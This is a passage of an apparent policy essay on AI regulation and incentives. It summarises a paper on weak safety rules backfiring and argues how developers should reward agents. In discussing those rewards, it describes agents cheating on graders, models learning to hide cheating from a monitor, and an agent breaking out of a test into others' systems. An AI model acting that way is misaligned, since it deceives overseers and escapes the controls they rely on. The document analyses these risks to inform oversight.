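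Whether a model can be stopped depends on how it is released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in an afternoon, so Gans's original case for trying it and watching closely is still fairly good. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the cautious column of the table applies, and developers should look for danger before release.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

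Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a weak safety rule can make a product less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, adapts it and sells the result. Each pays for its own improvements to safety and performance, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.

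In a simplified version with safety alone, each unit of safety in the finished product earns the developer and the specialist 10 each. Adding *n* units costs whoever adds them *n* squared.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Product must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
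| Developer's model must reach 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 74 | 85 |
| Model must reach 10 and product 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Without a rule, the specialist would stop at 5 if the developer added nothing, so the developer does its share. Once the law requires the product to reach 8, the developer can add nothing and rely on the specialist to make up the difference. This saves the developer 25 in costs and loses it only 20 in revenue. The specialist stops at the legal minimum, so the product is less safe than it was without one.

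Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only when the standard is weak, that is, no higher than the level of safety the market would have reached without it. It can happen when the rule falls on the specialist or on both companies, but not when it falls on the developer alone. A strict rule on both can leave each of them richer, as in the last row, because each can invest knowing that the other has to do the same, just as hockey players under a helmet rule can each wear one knowing that the others must too.

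This is a theoretical result, and nobody has yet shown a real AI law backfiring in this way. It also assumes that customers pay for safety. Where the harm falls entirely on people who aren't customers, companies may have invested little in safety to begin with, so a weak rule would have less to undermine. Still, the result should worry anyone who wants to regulate only the uses of AI and not the underlying models. California's law covers the model's developer, so by this reasoning it shouldn't backfire.

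### What developers should reward

Like the Saints' defenders, agents tend to do what the people in charge of them reward, so the most useful thing a developer can change is what gets rewarded.

An agent that cannot complete a task honestly can either cheat or report that the task is broken. Suppose a pass scores 1 and the grader catches one cheat in four. If a caught cheat scores 0, cheating scores 0.75 on average, so an honest report has to score more than 0.75 before training favours it. In most tests it scores nothing. If a caught cheat scores −3, cheating scores 0 on average, and any credit for an honest report is enough.

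Heavier penalties are risky, because when researchers rewarded models for satisfying a monitor, the models learned to hide their cheating. Rewarding honest reports is safer, but the developer has to check the reports, or agents will learn to call every hard task broken. Finding the impossible tasks before the test begins would be better still.

The same goes for staff. In June, people at OpenAI saw an alert and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Anyone in that position is weighing a certain delay today, which colleagues will complain about, against a danger that probably isn't real. A company that wants people to stop work when they see an alert has to treat false alarms as part of the job and hold the managers who set the targets responsible when nobody stops. Tagliabue reasoned similarly when he blamed the Saints' coaches rather than the players.

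### What regulators need

A regulator needs authority over what happens inside AI companies during training and testing, as well as at release. That authority has to cover both the developer of a model and the companies that build agents on it, or each will leave the safety work to the other.

Penalties have to match what a company gains by releasing sooner. If a company expects to earn $5 billion in the 20 weeks after a release, each week of delay costs it $250 million, which is 250 times California's maximum fine for a violation. An order to stop would influence that company more than a $1 million fine.

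Unlike in football, the conduct that matters leaves no visible injury, so inspectors should visit on a schedule rather than after an accident. There are so few frontier developers that the government could afford to keep people at each one. Inspectors need the backing of an agency with legal powers, as the nuclear industry's inspectors did at Peach Bottom. They also need information from insiders. A protected way to report problems, and a period in which companies can admit past incidents without punishment, would reveal some of what outsiders cannot see.

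Finally, regulators need proposals ready before the next incident, because attention fades quickly and lawmakers tend to use whatever is already available. A draft White House order on self-regulation by frontier developers had already circulated and stalled that summer, according to Transformer's *Think people hate AI now*. When the developers' leaders came to Washington in September, they signed a voluntary accord.

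The best kind of proposal would take effect automatically when a specified event occurs. Congress could decide now that if an agent breaks out of a test and enters somebody else's systems, the developer must stop that test and any related training until an inspector agrees that it can resume. People who think the danger is exaggerated could vote for this, since it would burden companies very little if they are right. It would also make waiting for evidence a more serious policy, because Congress would have settled in advance what counts as evidence and what must happen when it appears.
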